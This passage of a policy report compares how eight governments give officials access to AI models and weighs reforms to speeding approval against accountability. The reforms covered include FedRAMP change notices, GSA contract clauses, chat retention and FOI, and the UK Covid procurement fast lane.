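| United States | Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok and, outside the Pentagon, Claude | Sensitive unclassified; classified on separate networks | Central prices; FedRAMP, then each agency | Separate government clouds for the most sensitive work | Pentagon from December 2025; varies elsewhere |
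| United Kingdom | Copilot widely; Claude and ChatGPT in some departments | Set by each department | Frameworks or tenders; each department approves | Abroad possible for OFFICIAL, after a risk check | Varies; Treasury by June 2026 |
| Australia | Copilot; public chatbots; several suppliers through GovAI | OFFICIAL in public tools; PROTECTED in some approved ones | Central service or agency contracts | Onshore for GovAI Chat | Public tools encouraged from October 2025; GovAI Chat still a trial |
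| Canada | Cohere's Command A in CANChat; Copilot | Nothing sensitive or classified in CANChat | Central licence and platform | Canada for CANChat | Over 20 departments; all planned |
| Singapore | Commercial models through Pair; Gemini at some agencies | Internal government data | Central team builds and secures Pair | Disconnected local data centres for some sensitive work | From 2023 |
| South Korea | Selected private tools, largely local | Depends on data grade | Subscriptions; three authorities set rules | Inside government networks | Shared system announced November 2025 |
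| Japan | Anthropic and Amazon models; Japanese models on trial | Internal documents | Central agency builds and tests GENAI | Closed government network | From May 2026 |
| European Commission | Several models, including open and European ones | Internal information, depending on model | Central tool under Commission rules | Internal data kept from outside parties | October 2024; research arm from 2023 |

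Governments with similar laws can differ a lot in the AI access they give officials. Britain, Australia and Canada all have rules requiring competition in procurement, freedom of information laws and classification systems. A British Treasury official can consult a tool built on Claude and ChatGPT, while Canada's main in-house tool runs on Command A and may not be used for sensitive work. An Australian official may have an assistant approved for PROTECTED information or one limited to OFFICIAL, depending on the agency.

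Differences within Britain are better evidence than differences between countries, because all British central departments answer to the same Parliament and follow the same procurement, records and freedom of information laws. One department encouraged the use of Copilot, another built on two frontier models, and a third banned chatbots but later reversed the ban. Since the laws are the same, they can't explain these differences. Departmental policy, money and staff could, though the parliamentary answers don't show which mattered most.

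Governments with different disclosure laws have also ended up giving their staff similar AI tools. Singapore, which has no FOI law, gave its officials Pair in 2023. The European Commission's research arm introduced GPT@JRC the same year, even though EU law gives the public a right to documents. Japan also has a disclosure law, and it opened GENAI to 100,000 people at once. Disclosure rules therefore do not necessarily slow adoption. People have also used the EU right to ask about AI. In *I would like access to Guidelines for staff*, Le Borgne obtained the Commission's rules for its employees' use of online chatbots.

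Governments can still use AI models on closed networks. South Korea's separation policy clearly made outside chatbots harder to use, but Japan runs foreign models inside a closed network, and Singapore used email to reach some separated devices. These approaches require engineering work, which was also the main difficulty with ChatGPT at the Pentagon.

Singapore, Japan and the Commission each had a central technical team that could build a tool and get it approved for everyone, which fits the view that skills matter more than law. But central control is not enough by itself. Canada used it to favour a domestic model, and Australia was still running trials in the summer of 2026. The Joint Research Centre's *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026), based on 31 interviews, found keen civil servants whose organisations were mostly still working out how to use AI strategically and safely. Interviews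 can't show how much a change in the law would have helped.

### Why eight governments are too few

A government may or may not have each of six features: an FOI law, separated networks, a local hosting rule, a central technical team, a domestic AI company and a large budget. These features can combine in 64 ways, but the table covers only eight governments. Singapore's lead could come from its central team, its small size or its lack of an FOI law, and no country differs from Singapore in only one of these, so comparing countries can't separate their effects.

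The governments also count different things. Singapore reports monthly users, Japan reports people who may log in, and Britain's tax authority reports licences. A department with 50,000 licences may have fewer people using AI than one with 20,000 regular users. Most of these governments also don't publish the exact versions of their models, so it's hard to compare access lags. Governments that describe their assistants in detail may also be the ones with the most success to report.

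These governments' experiences are linked because they use the same suppliers. When Microsoft adds a better model to Copilot, officials in London, Canberra and Ottawa may all get it at about the same time, without any of their governments changing a rule.

Demand for AI can also change the rules. South Korea reformed network separation partly because officials wanted generative AI. If its use of AI now rises, the new framework will be part of the reason, but so will officials' existing demand for AI.

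South Korea may still offer the best chance to separate the two, because its institutions are adopting N2SF at different times. Researchers could measure how AI use changes when an institution switches, and compare that with the change over the same period at similar institutions that have not switched yet. The keenest institutions will probably switch first, so researchers would need several months of data from before the switch to see whether AI use was already rising faster there.

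## What each reform would speed up and what accountability it would cost

Most reforms that would give officials better models sooner would not need new legislation. The main exceptions are reforms that delay or block disclosure, because freedom of information rules are set by statute. But an executive that can speed up access by memo can also remove a check the same way, so the easiest reforms are sometimes the ones that most need a safeguard.

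### Approving a product once

Under FedRAMP's older process, a supplier had to ask permission before making a significant change to an approved service. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) describes this requirement as one of the biggest reasons suppliers built separate government versions of their products. Removing it could therefore save more time than the review itself took, because separate versions tend to fall behind the public one.

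Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the supplier now sorts each change into a category. Adding a model to an approved AI service is an "adaptive" change if it exposes no federal customer data to new services, and the supplier must tell customers within 10 business days after finishing it. For a "transformative" change, such as adding an outside service that affects federal data in a new way, the supplier must give 30 business days' notice before starting. Existing services must follow these rules from January 2027, with a grace period.

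The reform weakens an agency's power to refuse a change in advance. According to FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* (2025), the agency officials who authorise a service are "expected to account for the risk" that the supplier will change it. An official who approved one model is therefore responsible for the next one before she has seen it. The supplier also decides which category each change falls into. It must record its decision, but FedRAMP sees the records only if it asks. Inspecting a random sample of these records would be a safeguard that takes little work. FedRAMP can already require a supplier to get advance approval for changes as part of a formal plan to correct earlier failings.

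GSA has added another safeguard in its standard contract clause for AI. It issued the final clause as a departure from its own regulation, so the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 without legislation, and formal rulemaking will follow. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, explains that before replacing a model, a supplier must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new models side by side. The overlap lasts at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The government may also run its own automated tests on the system while its staff use it. If a change makes the model less truthful or weakens its guardrails, the supplier must report it within seven days, but that period starts only when the supplier notices.

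Agencies often buy through resellers, who may learn of a change no sooner than their customers do. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), written for companies that sell to the government, objected that resellers have no leverage to make a developer warn them. Under the final clause, a reseller that receives a developer's notice of a model's retirement must pass it on within five business days. That is fair to the reseller, but the agency gets only as much warning as the developer chooses to give. Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, which is long enough for a test if it starts promptly.

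### What skipping a review saves and misses

If we assume that every new model once needed a change request, and that each request took three to four months, a wait the compliance firm Ignyte says is possible, then skipping the request saves 13 to 17 weeks per release. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured on its index, that time is equivalent to about 3.5 to 4.6 points. If we also assume that the supplier releases a major model every three months, an agency under the old process would nearly always be at least one model behind.

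Now suppose that when the old model was unsure about a question, it answered from what it had learned in training. The new one sometimes sends a query to an outside search company instead, using words from the official's question. If the trade official asks whether a named bank could move its money before Thursday, the search company receives the bank's name and the day.

A reviewer who traced where the data went might well have caught that the new model sends some questions to a search company. Under FedRAMP's rules, the supplier should probably treat the change as transformative and notify customers before making it. But an engineer who saw it as only a change of model might classify it as adaptive. Customers might then not hear about it until ten business days afterward, in a notice that might not mention the searches. If staff ask 1,000 questions a working day and one in 50 triggers a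 search (both assumed figures), 200 questions will have gone to the search company by then.

The department could catch the problem by testing the new model with harmless questions before switching it on for staff. If a fault appears in a share *p* of questions, the chance that *n* test questions reveal it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 2%, about 150 questions give a 95% chance of revealing it. The department can't watch traffic leaving the supplier's servers, so it would need a log. According to Zava, GSA's clause requires suppliers of AI agents to provide a summary of the sources the system consulted, as far as the system records them. If the test takes a week, the department still gets the model 12 to 16 weeks sooner.

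The department would need to ask about 3,000 questions to have the same chance of catching a rarer fault, such as a search that happens once in 1,000 questions. Software could run them overnight and check the log.

Testing whether the advice has got worse takes staff time, because the department has to check many drafts. Suppose the old model misses a planted error in 5% of draft briefings and the new one, which is more prone to agreeing, misses it in 15%. With 20 drafts, the department would expect one miss from the old model and three from the new, a difference that could easily be luck. With 200 drafts, it would expect 10 and 30, which would be hard to put down to luck. A security review would probably not have caught this fault, so the department needs the test whether or not it skips the review.

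### Accepting another agency's approval

When agencies accept one another's authorisations to operate, their security staff do not each have to spend weeks reading the same evidence. Vaintrob and Hegseth both want this, and it mostly requires agencies to change their own policies.

An agency that relies on another's approval gives up a second review. Assuming each reviewer misses one serious fault in five, two independent reviewers would both miss only one in 25. In practice, reviewers read the same documents and are likely to miss the same faults, so giving up the second review loses less protection than those figures imply. The bigger danger is that suppliers will take their products to the least demanding agency first and use its approval everywhere. This would most harm people whose tax or health records are held by an agency that would have reviewed the product more carefully.

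The second agency could accept the first agency's evidence and still make its own decision. It would check only what differs between the two agencies, such as which files the model can access and who may use it. This check should take days. If the first agency later found a fault, it would have to tell every agency relying on its approval, and it should name an official responsible for doing so.

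### Boards that waive internal rules

The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that no statute imposes. Such a board can save a project months by waiving an internal sign-off that no longer serves a purpose. It helps less when the delay comes from engineering, as it mostly seems to have with ChatGPT on GenAI.mil.

A waiver weakens whatever check the rule provided, often testing, and the staff who rely on the system may never learn of the waiver. The Pentagon's board makes this worse because the under secretary who runs it also receives monthly progress reports on the department's main AI projects, and those reports focus on speed. An official whose projects look better when they go faster should not decide alone which tests to skip.

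The Department of War memorandum does not require waivers to be published or to expire. Both requirements would be easy to add. The board could give written reasons for each waiver, let it lapse after six months and send a list to the department's inspector general and to Congress, with secret details in a classified annex. If the board kept waiving the same rule, the department should probably abolish that rule for everyone.

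### Britain's fast lane for pandemic supplies

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Britain bought protective equipment without its usual competitions. Officials also set up a High Priority Lane for suppliers referred by ministers' offices, MPs, senior health staff and other officials. According to the National Audit Office's *Government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 47 of the 493 suppliers in that lane won contracts, compared with 104 of 14,892 in the ordinary lane. The success rate in the priority lane was nearly 14 times as high.

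Officials thought the referred suppliers were more credible or more urgent, which may explain part of the difference. Favouritism would produce the same pattern, and because officials did not always record who had made a referral, auditors could not easily tell whether it had contributed. One supplier, PestFix, was in the lane by mistake.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported on these purchases in July 2026. Almost £10 billion of the about £14.9 billion spent on protective equipment was wasted, according to Healthcare Management's *UK procurement unprepared for pandemic, Covid Inquiry finds*. The inquiry found no cronyism or corruption in the final contract awards, according to Courthouse News' *UK entered pandemic unprepared and wasted billions, Covid inquiry finds*, but it did find that referred suppliers were treated favourably. It concluded that the lane "should not have been set up". The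 High Court had already ruled the lane unlawful, as Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 5 report* notes. The Serious Fraud Office received 195 referrals of suspected fraud over equipment purchases, according to MLex's *UK Covid inquiry presses need for accountability, transparency in procurement* (2026).

The lane's benefits are harder to identify. The lane gave officials a way to handle offers of help while they were, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 Report*, "under intense pressure from ministers". But health and care staff still worked without adequate equipment.

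Skipping competition was only one cause of the waste. The country had also entered the pandemic with a lot of expired stock and depended too heavily on suppliers in China. This supports Vaintrob's warning that unprepared governments end up buying in a rush. The rush also did lasting damage to public trust, which supports the case for keeping the rules.

An emergency buying power should expire early, and officials should write down their reasons when they use it. In *The government must clean up its act on coronavirus contracts*, the Institute for Government accepted that the crisis was arguably unforeseen in March and April 2020 but found later direct awards hard to justify. The inquiry took a similar view of secrecy in *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE*, calling the preference for speed over openness "understandable at the outset". Auditors often could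 not find the written explanations that departments were supposed to keep for direct awards.

A bad AI purchase is easier to reverse than a bad purchase of gowns, because a department can cancel a chatbot subscription next month but can't return a warehouse of unusable gowns. It may also be harder to detect, since a nurse can see that a gown is torn, while a model that somebody has tampered with may look fine.

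FedRAMP's fast queue for chatbots was a much more open way to speed up approval. FedRAMP published its conditions and the name of the product at the front of the queue, so rivals could see what they had to do to join. It kept the security assessment and missed its target by months. A government that wants faster approval without favouritism may have to accept that it will take longer than ministers hope.

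### Contracts and teams ready before a crisis

Standing contracts with several suppliers, such as the Multiple Award Schedule and Britain's frameworks, make purchasing faster and require no new law. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to add its AI clause to the Schedule in November. Many agencies could then get those terms without negotiating them.

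The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement suggested that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading AI developers and publish a list of accepted companies. That would spare resellers a lot of work, but it would also strengthen the firms already on the list. A firm that appears after the list closes would lose the chance to compete, and in AI that firm may have the best model. GSA could reopen the list every six months and publish each order, and departments could choose between suppliers by running their own test questions.

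A central contract also gives whoever controls it power over every supplier at once. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the government may suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed this only until the supplier fixed a performance problem. The government may also test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that this could become a pretext for dropping companies whose models give answers officials dislike. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reported that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final wording left less room for political misuse than earlier drafts. Requiring GSA to give written reasons for a suspension would give the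 supplier something to challenge, and requiring notice, except in a security emergency, would give staff time to move their work.

With more suppliers, more companies can also learn what the government is working on from the questions it asks. GSA's clause protects "government usage context", which includes records that reveal the government's nonpublic activities only when combined, for example by showing a sudden rise in questions about one country's banks.

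Standing contracts won't help much in a crisis if nobody knows how to use them. Vaintrob proposes teams of outside AI experts whom agencies could bring in quickly under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an existing law on temporary secondments. She also proposes preparing simple guardrails in advance, including backup systems with staff who can take over if a model fails, and agreed limits on what agencies may hand over to AI. The Covid inquiry recommended something similar for medical supplies. It wants each of the UK's governments to keep a pool of officials trained in emergency procurement (Dunton, 2026, *Covid Inquiry*).

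Emergency teams weaken the ordinary checks on who works for government. Many of the best candidates will come from AI companies and may recommend their employer's model, at the expense of competitors and taxpayers. Agencies can deal with most of this before a crisis by vetting candidates, recording their financial interests and excluding them from decisions about their employer. If agencies wait until the crisis, they will be tempted to skip these steps.

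In an emergency, FedRAMP lets a supplier make even a transformative change without notice, but the supplier must afterwards provide all the usual documents and complete an assessment. The same approach could work for purchases, so long as payment stops if the paperwork never arrives. Someone other than the official who wants the model should decide what counts as an emergency.

### Keeping every chat for a short time

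Automatic capture would save officials from deciding, chat by chat, whether they have created a record, though it would not get a model to anyone sooner. It would also stop temporary chats from disappearing before anyone knows whether they matter. In exchange, departments would delete most chats fairly soon and release the rest later than they do now.

Storage would be cheap. If US officials have seven million exchanges a day, at an assumed 10 kilobytes each, excluding attachments, a working year produces about 17.5 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives.

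The retention period determines whether chats are still available when a dispute arises or reaches court. DSIT took eight weeks to release Peter Kyle's chats, but the court ruling in the humanities grants case came 13 months after the cancellations. If DOGE's chats had expired after six months, the prompts could have been deleted unless a lawyer had already ordered staff to keep them. Two years would probably cover most disputes of this kind. Chats behind important decisions should go into the permanent file before then, much as Australia's rules intend.

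The National Archives could approve such a schedule without Congress, but delaying access under the Freedom of Information Act would need legislation. A delay would most harm journalists and voters who learned only after an election what a minister had asked an AI before it. A sanctioned company might not get the chats until after its deadline to sue. The law could reduce these harms by giving courts, inspectors general and congressional committees access from the first day, and by setting a release date that the department can't extend.

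Contracts can undermine records capture. According to Zava, GSA's clause requires the supplier to permanently delete government data when the contract ends, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. A department that changes supplier could therefore lose its records if it takes no action. The June draft required suppliers to support the export of "interaction history" in open formats. A department should export its chats before the contract ends.

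### A protected space for exploratory prompts

In a protected space, the trade official could test a half-formed idea or ask what a correspondent bank is, knowing that nobody would publish the chat. The US National Archives already lets officials delete many chats like these. Shielding the chats from requesters or courts before they are deleted would take legislation.

This would hurt investigators, since the protected chats could include the ones that changed an official's mind. Congress would give up some accountability for a gain that nobody has measured.

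A narrower version could protect questions about facts and background but not requests for a recommendation. Software could end a chat's protection when an official copied an answer into a briefing, but it would miss advice that the official reworded. Departments should therefore seal protected chats for a few years instead of deleting them, so that a judge could open one if the decision later proved unlawful. The randomised test of disclosure warnings could help show whether officials would still speak freely.

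### Specialists who already have clearances

A standing group of cleared AI specialists could start work within days instead of waiting about eight months for Top Secret clearances. They could test each new model on classified networks and fix faults that the supplier's uncleared engineers may not see. The government could create the group under existing hiring powers, though paying enough to keep good people might require an act of Congress.

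The group would weaken the need-to-know rule. A specialist who moved between agencies could see more secrets in a year than most officials see in a career, and Jack Teixeira's leaks showed how much harm one technician with wide access can do. Most of the harm would fall on the agencies whose secrets leaked. To reduce the risk, agencies could give each specialist access for one job at a time, record every file she opens and end her access on the day the job is done. She should also wait some months before joining a company whose model she has tested, although too long a wait would deter the people the government most needs.

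Small suppliers would gain most, so defenders of competition have a reason to support this reform alongside people who worry about skills.

### Open-weight models that the government runs itself

Anybody with enough computers can run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. A government that hosts one on its own servers doesn't need a supplier's permission to use it or a supplier's engineers to maintain it. It can copy the model to unclassified and classified networks, although the model still needs approval for each network. The government doesn't need new legislation to do this, but it has to find the staff and computers that a supplier would otherwise provide.

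GSA's clause makes these models harder to buy than they might seem. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Nvidia and Microsoft had major concerns about the draft, which could have excluded open-source AI. The final version relaxes the rules on foreign control for "fully open" models, whose developers publish their code and training data as well as the weights, but not for models that are only open-weight. An agency buying an open-weight model therefore still has to consider who made it, which is sensible for advice on sanctions but leaves fewer models to choose from.

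Officials may get weaker advice if the open model lags behind the best commercial ones. The department would also lose the supplier as a check, because no company would report a fault within seven days or refuse a use it considered dangerous. People at risk from unlawful surveillance would depend entirely on the law and on officials' willingness to follow it. A department could partly make up for this with a testing team that does not report to the model's users, and with logs that an inspector general can read.

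Government hosting helps accountability in a way the other reforms don't, because the department can keep an exact copy of the model. An investigator can then give it the same prompt years later. The answers may vary, but she could run the prompt 100 times and count how many answers include a warning about the problem she is investigating. With a commercial model, she may have little more than a year to do this. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and scheduled its retirement for 14 months later.

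### Where the three views agree

Vaintrob, Sanchez-Graells, Brookings and other supporters of the three views have not commented on every reform, so the table's entries on what each group could accept are inferences from its arguments. "Conditional" means that the group could accept the reform with the safeguard described above.

| Reform | Loosen the rules | Keep the rules | Money, skills and old systems first | Still in dispute |
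|---|---|---|---|---|
| New versions follow an approved product | Accept | Conditional | Conditional, if staff can test | How long to test before the old model goes |
| Accepting another agency's approval | Accept | Conditional | Accept | Who answers for a fault the first agency missed |
| Boards that waive internal rules | Accept | Dispute | Doubt it would help much | Whether testing is a barrier or a protection |
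| Standing contracts with several suppliers | Accept | Conditional | Accept | Terms of use, and the power to suspend a supplier |
| Automatic capture with short retention | Accept, if it saves filing | Conditional | Accept, if software does the work | How long to keep ordinary chats |
| Delayed disclosure | Divided | Dispute | Little at stake | How long the public should wait |
| Protected exploratory prompts | Divided | Dispute | Little at stake | Whether fear of disclosure makes advice worse |
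| Standing group of cleared specialists | Accept | Conditional | Accept | Pay, and later jobs with suppliers |
| Government-hosted open-weight models | Divided, if the models are weaker | Divided, since no supplier can refuse | Conditional, if staff and computers exist | How much capability to give up for control |
| Emergency teams and guardrails | Accept | Conditional | Accept | Who declares an emergency, and when it ends |
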